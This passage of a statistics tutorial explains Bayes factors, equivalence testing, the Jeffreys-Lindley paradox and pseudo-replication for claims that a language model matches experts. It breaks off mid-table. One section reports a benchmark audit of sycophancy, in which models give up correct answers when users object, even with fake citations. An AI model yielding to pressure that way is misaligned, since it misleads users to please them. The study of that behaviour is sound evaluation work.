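Dablander and colleagues recommend the log-odds test as the default, mainly because it behaves more sensibly at the extremes, and also because the success rates of two groups are usually related. The second reason is weaker for models and experts than for two medical treatments. Language models sometimes fail at tasks that specialists find routine, and some have scored twice as high as specialists. An evaluator who expects differences that large might want a wider prior than the default. But the independent flat prior goes too far, since it implies that an evaluator can learn nothing about the difficulty of the questions from an expert score of 95%.

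They also warn that changing the width of one prior may not reveal the problem. In 12 of the 39 medical comparisons, no setting they tried for one test brought its Bayes factor into the range of the other test's. A report that shows only a few widths of the same kind of prior can therefore make a fragile result look stable.

### Testing for a negligible gap

Exact equality is usually the wrong hypothesis for a claim of expert-level performance. A model and a group of people are very unlikely to have exactly the same accuracy over a large pool of questions, and the claim doesn't require it. In a large study, a Bayes factor for exact equality can also give strong evidence against equality when the difference is small, as a difference test can. If the experts scored 60% and the model 57%, with 10,000 answers each, the flat prior would give a BF10 of about 200 in favour of a difference, even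 though 3 points is well inside the margin.

Psychologists Richard Morey and Jeffrey Rouder developed Bayes factors for an interval null in 2011, as the Bayesian counterpart of an equivalence test. These Bayes factors compare the hypothesis that $D$ lies within the margin with the hypothesis that it lies outside, rather than testing whether $D$ is exactly zero.

Liao, Midya and Berg (2019), in *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)*, give a simple way to calculate a Bayes factor for equivalence. The evaluator sets one prior over all possible gaps between model and expert performance, then calculates the odds that the gap lies within the equivalence margin, before and after seeing the data. The Bayes factor is the posterior odds divided by the prior odds.

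For the invented dataset, with independent flat priors, the calculation has three steps.

1. Before the data, the probability that two random accuracies lie within 10 points of each other is $1-0.9^2=0.19$.
2. After the data, the posterior for $D$ is centred near +3.9 points with a standard deviation of about 6.8 points. The probability that $D$ lies between −10 and +10 points is about 0.79.
3. The Bayes factor in favour of a negligible gap is therefore

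$$\frac{0.79/0.21}{0.19/0.81}\approx 16$$

An evaluator who accepts this prior and declares a match has a 21% chance of being wrong, because that is the probability that the gap is larger than the margin. The evaluator could still report "strong" evidence that the model matches the experts, since the same calculation gives a Bayes factor above 10, which researchers commonly call strong.

The two statements are compatible because a Bayes factor measures how much the data change the odds, while the posterior probability also depends on the prior odds. The flat prior put the odds of a match at about 1 to 4, and the data raised them to nearly 4 to 1, which is a large change but still not close to certainty.

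The label can be even more misleading with a narrower margin. If the margin is 5 points, the prior probability of a match is about 0.10 and the posterior probability is about 0.47. The Bayes factor is about 8 in favour of a match, even though a match is slightly less likely than not.

An evaluator could avoid this by giving a match a prior probability of 50% and leaving the rest of the prior unchanged. With the 10-point margin, a Bayes factor of 16 would then give a match a posterior probability of 94%. But the evaluator would need to justify the 50%, for example by showing that an earlier version of the model scored close to experts on similar questions. An evaluator who reports only the Bayes factor leaves readers to supply the prior odds, and many will assume even odds without noticing.

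Changing the margin can also reverse a Bayesian result. Liao and colleagues analysed deaths in 22 trials of beta-blocker drugs given after a heart attack, and tested whether the average effect on the log odds of death was larger than a margin. The Bayes factor in favour of a meaningful effect was 35.6 with a margin of 0.1, 4.37 with a margin of 0.2 and 0.41 with a margin of 0.3. The data were the same each time, but they scaled the prior along with the margin. Bayesian evaluators therefore need to fix the margin in advance, as classical ones do.

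### Reading the posterior directly

The psychologist John Kruschke recommends a different procedure, which uses the posterior without a Bayes factor. The evaluator first defines a region of practical equivalence (ROPE), the range of gaps small enough to neglect, and then computes the 95% highest density interval, the shortest range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. The evaluator accepts that the gap is negligible if the whole interval lies inside the ROPE, and rejects that claim if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise, the result is undecided.

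For the invented dataset, the 95% interval runs from about −9.5 to +17.3 points. It crosses the upper edge of a ROPE of −10 to +10 points, so the result is undecided. This rule is stricter than TOST because it uses a 95% interval instead of a 90% one. If both sides had the same score of around 60%, passing would require about 180 answers per side, compared with 130 for TOST.

Liao and colleagues object that "undecided" can mean that nearly all of the posterior lies inside the ROPE or that only half of it does. They suggest reporting the posterior probability of each hypothesis and accepting one only if its probability exceeds a set level, such as 95%. The result for the invented dataset is still undecided under that rule, but a reader also learns that the probability of a negligible gap is 79%.

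*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to combine human and AI judgements. In one, a person sees the AI system's advice before deciding. In the other, the person and the system judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The researchers treated accuracy differences within 1 percentage point as practically equivalent.

Across ten datasets, separate judgements were 4.45 points more accurate, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27. The whole interval lies outside the region of practical equivalence (ROPE), so the difference is practically significant under Kruschke's rule. For the most skilled third of the participants, the advantage was 1.9 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 3.2. This interval crosses the edge of the ROPE, so the result would be "undecided" under the same rule. Berger and colleagues report that 92%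 of the posterior lay beyond the ROPE, so a practically significant advantage was likely, though not certain.

The same posterior can be used to assess several of the claims that "expert level" might mean. The next table uses the invented dataset, the flat priors and the 10-point margin. Each Bayes factor compares the claim with its opposite.

| Claim | Prior probability | Posterior probability | Bayes factor for the claim |
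|---|---|---|---|
| The gap is negligible | 0.19 | 0.79 | 16 |
| The model is not meaningfully worse | 0.60 | 0.98 | 32 |
| The model is better | 0.50 | 0.72 | 2.5 |
| The model is meaningfully worse | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The last row is the most useful to a safety team. The data have cut the probability of the reassuring claim, that the model is meaningfully worse than the experts, from 41% to 2%. The evaluator can therefore say that this claim is probably false, whereas the classical test showed only that it had not been established.

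The posterior probability is about 0.02 that $D$ is below −10 points and about 0.19 that it is above +10. These match the two p-values from TOST because the calculations are nearly the same with a flat prior and a sample of this size. The numbers mean different things, however. TOST compares each p-value with 0.05, while the Bayesian analysis subtracts both probabilities from 1 to get the probability of a match.

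The posterior is much less sensitive to the prior than the Bayes factor is. Replacing the independent flat priors with those of the log-odds test raises the posterior probability of a negligible gap from 0.79 to about 0.81. But it roughly doubles the prior probability, from 0.19 to about 0.39, so the Bayes factor falls from 16 to between 6 and 7. Dablander and colleagues found the same pattern in the medical trials, where their two tests gave very different Bayes factors but very similar posterior estimates of the differences.

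Liao and colleagues explain that a wider prior makes the hypothesis of a large gap predict the data less well, which raises the Bayes factor in favour of a match. A wider prior also makes a large gap more probable before the data are seen, which lowers the prior odds of a match. These two changes largely cancel in the posterior.

The drawback of this stability is that Kruschke's procedure starts from a continuous prior, which gives no special weight to a gap of exactly zero. Dablander and colleagues consider the resulting intervals unsuitable for testing a precise hypothesis. This objection is serious when an effect may be truly absent, as in research on a drug that may do nothing. It matters less when comparing a model with experts, because exact equality is not plausible there.

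### The dispute over small samples

Researchers have debated whether Bayes factors are better at detecting a match. In *Decisions about equivalence* (2023), Maximilian Linde, Jorge Tendeiro and colleagues compared TOST, the ROPE procedure and the interval-null Bayes factor. They used two groups of 50 to 500 cases, margins of 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations, and Bayes factor thresholds of 3 and 10.

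With small groups, TOST and the ROPE procedure in many settings never declared a match, even when the true difference was zero, while the Bayes factor did so fairly often. TOST and ROPE generally needed more than 250 cases a group to be useful, even with margins of 0.2 or 0.3. Linde and colleagues concluded that researchers should rely more on Bayes factors, especially when they cannot collect much data. In *Preprint*, a summary on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, they acknowledge that the Bayes factor also declared a match more often than the other two methods did when the true difference was outside the margin.

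Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, replied to the version that appeared online that year. They argued that the comparison was unfair because it allowed the methods different rates of false matches. A method that declares a match more readily detects more real matches but also produces more false ones.

They repeated the simulations with 25,000 datasets for each of 1,836 combinations of settings. This time they adjusted the Bayes factor threshold and the width of the ROPE interval so that each method would declare a false match equally often when the true difference was exactly at the margin. They also included a classical equivalence test that is more powerful than TOST in small samples. After the adjustment, that test, the ROPE procedure and the Bayes factor detected real matches almost equally often, and the width of the prior no longer visibly affected the results.

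Limiting false matches to 5% required a Bayes factor threshold between 4.0 and 196.2, depending on the sample size, margin and prior. The usual thresholds of 3 and 10 were far too lenient in some settings. With a margin of 0.1 standard deviations and a common prior, Linde and colleagues had found that both gave false-match rates above 60%.

The invented example shows the same trade-off. No result can pass TOST at that sample size, but an interval-null Bayes factor with flat priors exceeds 10 whenever the observed gap is 6 points or less. That would happen in about 65% of studies if the model and the experts were equal, but also in about 30% if the true gap were 10 points. Lowering the threshold to 3 would raise the rate of false matches at that 10-point gap to nearly 60%.

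Raising the threshold to about 24 would lower the rate of false matches to about 6%, but only observed gaps of 0 or 1 point would then pass. A study would find a gap that small only 17% of the time even if the accuracies were equal. Most of the Bayes factor's apparent advantage at this sample size therefore comes from accepting more false matches.

Campbell and Gustafson point out that the Bayesian threshold has a different purpose from the classical one, and they do not conclude that it is arbitrary. A classical test limits the rate of false matches at every true gap outside the margin. A Bayes factor can minimise the average loss from errors if the prior describes the situations in which people will use the test. If a false match is $k$ times as bad as a missed one, an evaluator should declare a match when the posterior odds in its favour are above $k$.

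The posterior odds of a match in the invented example are about 3.8 to 1. The evaluator should declare a match if both errors are equally harmful, but a seller should not if its customers would lose five times as much from a false match as from a missed one. This approach makes the harm from each error explicit, but the evaluator must also defend the flat prior, which gave a match only a 19% chance before the test.

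In *Practical Implications of Equating Equivalence Tests*, Linde, Tendeiro and colleagues (2024) answered that the calibrated results "have little bearing" on how researchers use the methods in practice. This is a fair objection, because researchers usually apply conventional thresholds instead of running simulations to find a new one for each study. But it makes the error rates at those thresholds more important. Someone who reads that a Bayes factor of 10 supports a match needs to know how often the same study would support a match when there is none.

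Neither side's simulations show that one method gets more information from a small sample. When TOST reports only that equivalence was not established, the Bayes factor still measures how strongly the data support equivalence or a difference. This helps an evaluator who cannot recruit more experts, but a posterior distribution or a confidence interval could help in much the same way, because both show which differences between the model and the experts the data do not rule out.

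### A null result from 28 observations

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026), an audit of a language-model benchmark, shows how a small sample can lead to a claim of no effect. The paper studies sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give up a correct answer when a user objects. The benchmark uses objections of four strengths, from a bare "I think you are wrong" to a fake citation. The researchers tested whether models abandon correct answers more often when the objection also names a specific answer.

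Naming an answer made a large difference with the two weakest kinds of objection. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, followed the user 49.5 and 47.5 percentage points more often. The benchmark's two stronger kinds of objection already named an answer, so the researchers expected adding one to change little.

For objections with a fake citation, the remaining difference was 4.3 points, based on 28 effective observations, with an equivalence bound of 9.0 points. BF01 was 3.95, which Gupta and colleagues label "favors null". For objections with a made-up justification, the difference was 5.9 points, with 39 observations and a bound of 11.4 points. BF01 was 2.64, which they label "inconclusive". In a caption elsewhere in the paper, they nevertheless describe both results as "a null naming effect".

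If an effect and no effect are equally likely at the outset, a BF01 of 3.95 leaves a one-in-five chance of some effect, and another prior might have given a smaller Bayes factor. The bound of 9 points is also wide by the study's own standards. In a separate 191-question experiment on the same model, the researchers treat a change of 5.1 points as a real effect. A difference of 4.3 points would probably have mattered to them if they had measured it as precisely.

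The study also contains a much stronger null result. On another model, Qwen3-4B, moving an instruction about the format of the answer changed the rate by 0.7 points across 196 questions. The result passed TOST with a bound of 4.5 points fixed in advance (p = 0.0415), and its BF01 was 11.89. Gupta and colleagues call this their one confirmed null, and the extra confidence is justified because the data rule out effects larger than that fairly small bound.

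Their main argument does not depend on the weaker result, because it requires only that naming an answer matters far less when the objection already names one. The fall from almost 50 points to about 5 supports that well. Even with this Bayes factor, 28 observations would be a poor basis for claiming that the effect is absent or that a model matches experts.

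## Bayes factor thresholds and how they relate to p-values

Researchers often judge a Bayes factor by comparing it with a threshold, usually 3 or 10. Both numbers go back to Harold Jeffreys, who developed many of the first Bayes factor tests in the 1930s. He separated his grades of evidence at half-powers of ten, which are about 3.2, 10, 32 and 100. Later users rounded these to 3, 10, 30 and 100.

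These boundaries are conventions that Jeffreys did not derive from error rates or from the harm a wrong answer would cause. *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values* (Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers, 2026) quotes his remark that an error of a factor of 3 in a Bayes factor would seldom matter. An error that large can move a result by a whole grade.

### The scales, and what they mean as probabilities

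Later statisticians changed both the labels and the boundaries. Statlect's *Jeffreys scale* lists a version that keeps the rounded boundaries but calls the lowest grades "anecdotal" and "moderate". It also lists the scale from Kass and Raftery's *Bayes Factors* (1995), which has fewer grades and puts the boundaries at 3, 20 and 150. These correspond to round values, about 2, 6 and 10, of twice the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor.

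The last two columns of the table show how the lowest Bayes factor in each range changes a hypothesis's starting probability of 50% or 10%.

| Bayes factor | Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Barely worth mentioning | Barely worth mentioning | 50% | 10% |
| 3 to 10 | Substantial | Positive | 75% | 25% |
| 10 to 30 | Strong | Positive up to 20, then strong | 91% | 53% |
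| 30 to 100 | Very strong | Strong | 97% | 77% |
| Over 100 | Decisive | Strong up to 150, then very strong | 99% | 92% |

The Bayes factor of 16 for a negligible gap in the invented dataset is "strong" for Jeffreys but only "positive" for Kass and Raftery.

The starting probability matters more than the label given to the Bayes factor. Suppose an evaluator gives a small, cheap model a 10% chance of matching experts, which is prior odds of 1 to 9. A Bayes factor of 3 in favour of a match raises that to only 25%. The evaluator would need a Bayes factor of 27 to reach 75%, and 171 to reach 95%.

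### Why a p-value has no fixed Bayes factor

In a test of exact equality, a Bayes factor of 3 or 10 does not correspond to any particular p-value. One reason is that a p-value depends only on the hypothesis under test, while a Bayes factor also depends on the alternative.

A Bayes factor depends on which alternative hypothesis is tested. Aust and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads five times in a row. If the coin is fair, the one-sided p-value is 0.031. The data are 32 times more probable if the coin has two heads, which is strong evidence for a two-headed coin over a fair one. If the alternative is instead that the person tossing the coin has a slight bias towards heads, with a probability of about 51.5%, the Bayes factor is only 1.17.

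The other reason is sample size. In the next table, the model stays at 62% and the experts at 58%, and only the number of answers changes. The Bayes factors compare the hypothesis that accuracy is equal with the hypothesis that it differs, using the flat priors from the previous section.

| Answers a side | p-value | BF01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.56 | 4.9 |
| 300 | 0.32 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 3.4 |
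| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 3,000 | 0.002 | 0.2 |

As the number of answers grows, the p-value falls steadily, but the evidence for equality first rises and then falls. With 2,000 answers a side, a difference test rejects equal accuracy at the 0.01 level, while the Bayes factor is close to 1 and favours neither hypothesis. The Bayes factor also depends on the prior. The log-odds test with its default settings would give a BF01 of about 0.6 for the same 4,000 answers.

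An approximation that Jeffreys published in 1935 shows why the two measures separate. Wagenmakers and Ly (2021), in *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, reproduce it along with his exact formula, which is the same as the one that gave 4.9 for the invented dataset. For $n$ answers a side, an overall accuracy of $p$ and an observed gap of $z$ standard errors, it simplifies to

$$\text{BF}_{01}\approx\sqrt{\frac{n}{4\pi\,p(1-p)}}\;e^{-z^2/2}$$

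The p-value depends only on $z$, while the Bayes factor also contains a term that grows with the square root of $n$. For the invented dataset, that term is 5.8 and the exponential is 0.85, so the Bayes factor is their product, 4.9.

The square root comes from the width of the prior. As the sample grows, the data restrict the plausible sizes of the gap to a smaller part of the range that the prior allowed, and the Bayes factor penalizes the hypothesis of a difference for the prior probability it placed on the rest. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) calls this penalty the "Ockham factor", after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable.

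### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

If the p-value stays the same as the sample size increases, the Bayes factor in favour of equality grows without limit. This is called the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. In 1957, the statistician Dennis Lindley described a result that is significant at the 5% level even though the rejected hypothesis has a posterior probability of 95%.

This would happen with the flat priors and even prior odds if a model led the experts by 0.6 points, with about 51,000 answers from each. A lead of 0.6 points is unlikely if the accuracies are equal, but even less likely if the true gap could be anything up to 100 points.

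No comparison with experts is that large, but p-values and Bayes factors start to conflict more mildly at ordinary sample sizes. With more than about 140 answers per side and accuracies near 60%, a result with a p-value of 0.05 slightly favours equality under the flat priors. At about 1,300 answers per side, the same p-value gives a BF01 of 3.

Statisticians disagree about what to conclude. *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) points out that if the accuracies really differ, the p-value cannot stay fixed as the sample grows. The table above illustrates this, with both methods favouring a difference by 3,000 answers a side. But this argument applies to an evaluator who keeps collecting data, and someone with one finished study and a p-value of 0.04 still gets conflicting answers from the two methods.

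*Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) removes the conflict between Bayes factors and p-values with priors that are completely indifferent to sample size. An evaluator who expects gaps of a particular size, such as 10 or 20 points, could not use these priors, because that expectation does not change with the number of questions.

Wagenmakers and Ly argue that the paradox follows from any reasonable measure of evidence. They also show that it appears whenever the sceptic's prior is more concentrated around zero than the prior of the person who claims an effect, even if the sceptic's hypothesis is not exactly zero.

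The dispute is about whether the two scores are exactly equal, so it matters less for claims of expert-level performance. With a margin of 10 points, a lead of 0.6 points measured this precisely counts as a match, whether or not it differs from zero.

The paradox is also uncommon in practice. Velidi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Jeffreys's approximate objective Bayes factor*, calculated approximate Bayes factors for 71,126 findings from clinical trials. An abstract in Bayesian Spectacles' *From P-values to Bayes Factors with eJAB* reports 487 instances of the paradox, less than 1% of the findings. Weak evidence was a much more common problem, since 35.5% of the results significant at 0.05 gave no more than "anecdotal" evidence.

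### An approximate conversion

A reader who knows both the p-value and the sample size can estimate one particular Bayes factor. Bayesian Spectacles' *From p-values to Bayes Factors with 3p√n* summarises a rule that the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers derived from Jeffreys's work. For a two-sided p-value of 0.10 or less,

$$\text{BF}_{01}\approx 3p\sqrt{n}$$

For p-values up to 0.10, BF01 is approximately $3p\sqrt{n}$, so a p-value of 0.05 with an $n$ of 100 gives a BF01 of about 1.5, slightly in favour of no effect. The approximation is $\sqrt{pn}$ for p-values from 0.10 to 0.50 and $p^{1/4}\sqrt{n}$ for p-values above 0.50.

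Here $n$ is an effective sample size, commonly set to half the number of answers on each side when the two groups are of equal size. In the example with 2,000 answers a side, $n$ is 1,000 and the p-value is 0.0098, so the rule gives 0.93, almost the same as the exact result. For the original 100 answers a side, it gives 6.1, while the exact result is 4.9.

The rule assumes a unit-information prior, a wide prior that contains about as much information as a single observation. It also requires an estimate with a roughly normal sampling distribution and a p-value not adjusted for multiple comparisons. The documentation for *p_to_bf*, an R function that applies the rule, says it rests on "a vast amount of assumptions" and recommends another method.

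Aust and colleagues found that the underlying approximation works well when the prior is wide. They compared it with standard Bayes factors for 704 published t-tests, which compare averages, and the two differed by more than a factor of 3 only in very small samples. The approximation also closely matched the Bayes factors for the 39 medical comparisons that Dablander and colleagues had analysed, as long as both calculations used the same prior.

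With a unit-information prior, BF01 cannot exceed about $\sqrt{n}$, even if the two scores are identical. For 100 answers a side, that limit is about 7, slightly above the 5.8 that the flat priors give when both sides score 60%. With the flat priors, an evaluator who requires a BF01 of 10 before accepting equal accuracy would need about 300 answers a side, and even then only a near tie would pass.

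For the claim that the model is better, a one-sided p-value converts directly to a posterior probability. If the prior treats both directions alike, the p-value is approximately the posterior probability that the model is actually worse. In the invented dataset, the p-value is 0.28, which matches the posterior probability of 0.72 (1 − 0.28) that the model is better. The conversion needs no separate adjustment for sample size, because neither hypothesis concentrates its probability on a single value.

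### The most that a p-value can show

Without knowing the prior or the sample size, a reader can still limit how strongly a p-value speaks against equality. Thomas Sellke, M. J. Bayarri and James Berger published the best-known limit in 2001. For p-values below about 0.37,

$$\text{BF}_{10}\le\frac{-1}{e\,p\ln p}$$

If the accuracies are equal, every p-value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the probability density is 1 throughout that range. If they differ, small p-values are more likely. A simple family of densities with this property is $\xi p^{\xi-1}$, where $\xi$ lies between 0 and 1 and smaller values of $\xi$ make small p-values more common.

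Dividing this density by 1 gives the Bayes factor for a difference. For a given p-value, this Bayes factor is largest when $\xi = -1/\ln p$, and putting that value into the formula gives the upper limit for any alternative in this family.

The table gives the limit for several p-values, and the limits for two other kinds of alternative that Aust and colleagues also discuss. One is a normal prior centred on zero, with the width that gives the largest Bayes factor. The other predicts exactly the gap that the study observed.

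| p-value | Sellke limit on BF10 | Best normal prior | Alternative equal to the observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 6.5 | 28 |
| 0.005 | 14 | 11 | 51 |
| 0.001 | 53 | 41 | 224 |

The last column shows that the Sellke limit does not cover every possible alternative. But an evaluator could reach the values in that column only by predicting the gap exactly in advance or by choosing the prediction after seeing the data.

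A p-value of 0.05 is therefore weak evidence by any of the scales above, unless the alternative was unusually precise. At even prior odds, a Bayes factor of 2.5 still leaves a 29% probability, not 5%, that the model and the experts are equally accurate. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues used this kind of comparison in 2018 when they proposed 0.005 as the threshold for claims of new discoveries.

These numbers are upper limits, and the actual Bayes factor may be far lower. With 2,000 answers on each side and a p-value of 0.01, the Sellke limit is 8, but the flat priors give a BF10 of only 1.1. The limit also doesn't measure evidence for equality. A large p-value might come with a BF01 of 5 or 50, depending on the sample and the prior.

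### How often a threshold gives a false difference

A Bayes factor threshold limits false positives when a point null is true, because BF10 then reaches $k$ with probability at most $1/k$. A threshold of 3 therefore leads to a false finding of a difference in at most a third of such studies, and a threshold of 10 in at most a tenth.

BF10 is the probability of the data under a difference divided by their probability under the null. Its average when the null is true is the sum of its values for all possible data, each multiplied by the probability of those data under the null. The multiplication cancels the denominator, leaving the probabilities of all possible data under a difference, which add up to 1. Because BF10 is never negative and averages 1 when the null is true, its probability of being $k$ or more is then at most $1/k$.

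BF10 is an e-value, which means that it is never negative and its average is at most 1 if the null is true. By Jean Ville's theorem, if the null is true, the probability that BF10 ever reaches $k$ is at most $1/k$, even if the evaluator checks repeatedly and stops the study early.

Ordinary p-values don't protect against repeated checking. If the model and the experts perform equally well, an evaluator who checks ten times at equal intervals, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, would find a false difference about 19% of the time. With no limit on the number of checks, the evaluator would be certain to find one eventually.

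Early stopping is tempting when expert answers are expensive. An evaluator could recruit specialists one at a time and stop once the Bayes factor was large enough. The guarantee then holds under several conditions:

- The evaluator fixes the prior before seeing the data and does not switch to another one later.
- The Bayes factor uses every answer collected up to that point, and the evaluator does not pick the most striking result from several benchmarks.
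- The probability model is right. If one expert's answers are related to each other but the calculation treats them as independent, the guarantee fails.
- The null specifies the probability of every possible result. "The accuracies are equal" does not, because it leaves the shared accuracy unknown.

The flat-prior test fails the last condition. Its guarantee holds on average over all possible shared accuracies, but may not hold at each one. This makes no practical difference in a single study with 100 answers per side and a shared accuracy of 60%, because BF10 reaches 3 only if the observed gap is at least 17 points. That happens in about 2% of such studies, far below the limit of a third.

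The guarantee also requires the exact Bayes factor. An approximation such as $3p\sqrt{n}$ can overstate the evidence for a difference when the sample is small, as it is when an evaluator checks early.

### How often a threshold gives a false match

The guarantee limits how often an evaluator wrongly finds a difference, but not how often they wrongly find a match at any particular true gap, which is the more important error for many expert-level claims.

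The next table shows how often a study with 100 answers from the model and 100 from the experts would reach a Bayes factor threshold of 3 in each direction. The calculations use the flat priors and assume that the mean of the model's accuracy and the experts' accuracy is 60%.

| True gap | BF01 of at least 3 (supports equality) | BF10 of at least 3 (supports a difference) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
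| 0 points | 76% | 2% | 22% |
| 6 points | 60% | 6% | 34% |
| 10 points | 39% | 17% | 44% |
| 12 points | 28% | 26% | 46% |
| 20 points | 4% | 70% | 26% |

A true gap of 6 points would count as a match at the 10-point margin, so evidence for equality does little harm there. A gap of 12 points is outside the margin, but more than a quarter of studies would still produce "moderate" evidence that the accuracies are equal, slightly more than would produce equally strong evidence of a difference.

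A similar guarantee applies to BF01, which would reach 3 in at most a third of studies if the true accuracies came from the evaluator's prior for a difference. But this guarantee averages over all the gaps that the prior produces. The flat priors mostly produce large gaps, which rarely lead to a false finding of equality, so the average error rate can be low even though the rate is high for gaps near the margin, such as the 39% at 10 points.

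When the true accuracy gap is 12 points, raising the threshold to 5 would cut the rate of false support for equality to about 10%. But only about 39% of studies would then support equality when the accuracies were equal. More data helps much more. With 400 answers a side and a threshold of 3, the rate of false support at a 12-point gap falls to about 3%.

Stopping early makes false matches more common. Near 60% accuracy, a tie after only about 30 answers per side is enough for a BF01 of 3. An evaluator who hopes to report a match and checks repeatedly up to 100 answers has more chances to reach that threshold than a single check would give.

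### Bayes factors near 1

Some papers treat a Bayes factor close to 1 as evidence of no difference, repeating the usual mistake with non-significant p-values.

van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen (2019), in *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models*, trained 125 small language models and tested their grammar. They varied the size of the models and the amount of training text, and used Bayes factors to compare accuracies. They wrote that a BF10 below 1 "indicates that there is no difference in accuracy", while a value above 10 is strong evidence of one.

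This rule requires much more evidence to find a difference than to find none. It would also classify a BF10 of 0.95 as "no difference", although the data would be almost equally probable under either hypothesis. If the model in the invented example scored 62% and the experts 58% on 1,900 questions each, BF10 would be about 0.95 and the p-value about 0.01. An evaluator using the rule would report no difference, even though a difference test would detect one.

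The paper's main conclusions do not depend on this mistake. Van Schijndel and colleagues give Bayes factors of 0.1 or 0.2 when they report that more training text or a larger model made no overall difference. These are BF01s of about 10 and 5. But for one type of sentence, they report only that the Bayes factor was below 1 when the training text increased eightfold, so readers cannot tell whether this is fairly good evidence of no improvement or no evidence at all.

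*Models of reference production* (Same, Chen and van Deemter, 2023) draws a similar conclusion from a Bayes factor near 1. The paper compares systems that choose between a name, a pronoun and a description when a text mentions someone again. On one dataset, the best system scored 71.7% and the worst 66.9%, with a Bayes factor of 1.4. The paper first says, correctly, that this provides no evidence of a difference, but later says the analysis "confirmed" that the newer and older systems perform similarly.

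A Bayes factor of 1.4 cannot confirm that a language model matches expert performance, whichever hypothesis it favours. A gap of 4.8 points on 1,038 test items would even be statistically significant (p = 0.02) in an ordinary difference test that treated the two sets of answers as independent.

Some more recent papers handle Bayes factors near 1 better. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked 815 people for their views on AI before and after they read texts about it, some of which described AI systems in human terms. They distinguish evidence for an effect, evidence against a meaningful effect, and data that cannot separate the two.

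When they tested whether the wording mattered more for language models than for recommendation systems, the results for four outcomes favoured no difference, with BF01 values from 3.14 to 4.73. They called the rest inconclusive and said they had no consistent evidence for or against a difference. They also warned that results favouring the null do not show that the effect is exactly zero.

Their treatment implies that values between 1/3 and 3 are inconclusive. The lowest of the four results, 3.14, is above 3 but just below Jeffreys's original boundary of 3.16, so its label depends on that rounding. Hou and colleagues also use the labels inconsistently. In a separate analysis, they call a BF10 of 2.67 "strong evidence", although all of the scales above put it in the lowest grade.

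In *Reviving Reflection-in-Action*, Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley (2026) studied nine design students who prompted an AI image generator with text, sketches, or sketches with short labels. The Bayes factors for the variety of the students' ideas were 0.52 and 1.41. The researchers are similarly cautious about these results, calling them "anecdotal" and too weak for a firm conclusion in either direction.

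Those Bayes factors compare opposite directions of an effect, such as sketching leading to more variety than text or to less. A value of 0.52 means a probability of about 34% that sketching leads to more. Even a value of exactly 1 would not be evidence that the two methods are equally good, because the test does not include that hypothesis. Likewise, if an evaluator tests only whether a model is better or worse than experts, no Bayes factor from that test can support a claim that the model matches them.

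## What counts as independent evidence: experts, questions and repeated runs

The tests so far have treated the invented dataset as 200 independent answers. If some of those answers are related, they contain less information than 200 independent ones would, and both p-values and Bayes factors can overstate the evidence. Statisticians call this mistake pseudo-replication.

A comparison between a model and experts could have come out differently if the evaluator had recruited other experts, written other questions, or rerun the model, whose output is usually partly random. Which of these matter depends on the claim.

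| What could have been different | A claim that has to allow for it | A claim that does not |
|---|---|---|
| The experts | The model matches experts of this kind | The model matches these five people |
| The questions | The model matches experts on questions of this kind | The model matches experts on this test |
| The run | The model typically scores this high | The model scored this high once |

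Most evaluators use their questions to measure a wider ability, so the uncertainty in their results includes the luck of which questions they wrote. Sometimes, though, only the fixed set of questions matters. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential questions of the same kind "generalized accuracy". They tested 22 models on three benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

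The usual standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. In the invented example, $D$ is a gap in generalized accuracy because it covers the whole pool of questions. A comparison with people also requires deciding whether the claim covers only the experts tested or the wider group they represent.

### Five experts with different abilities

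Suppose the five experts got 7, 9, 12, 14 and 16 of their 20 questions right. The total is still 58, but the scores run from 35% to 80%, with a standard deviation of about 18 points. Luck on a 20-question test would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points if the experts were equally good, or about 10.5 points if their abilities differ as much as these scores suggest. The variance in scores is the variance from luck plus the variance in true accuracy, so the experts' true accuracies have an estimated standard deviation of $\sqrt{18.2^2-10.5^2}$, or about 15 points.

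With $m$ experts answering $k$ questions each, an average accuracy of $p$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between experts, the standard error of the experts' average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{m}+\frac{p(1-p)-\sigma^2}{mk}}$$

This gives a standard error of 8.2 points for the invented experts, compared with 4.9 if their answers were independent. Their 100 answers give about as much information as 36 independent ones. The model's standard error is 4.9 points, so the standard error of the gap rises from 6.9 to 9.5 points.

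The model then fails the non-inferiority test that it had narrowly passed. Its observed lead of 4 points is 1.47 standard errors above −10, and the p-value rises from 0.02 to 0.07. That p-value is still too low, because the estimate of 15 points comes from only five people. A t-test, which allows for a standard error estimated from few observations, gives about 0.09.

The Bayes factors also weaken. The table approximates this by treating the experts' 100 answers as 36 independent answers with the same accuracy, using the same flat priors and 10-point margin as before.

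| Result | Answers treated as independent | Experts differ by 15 points |
|---|---|---|
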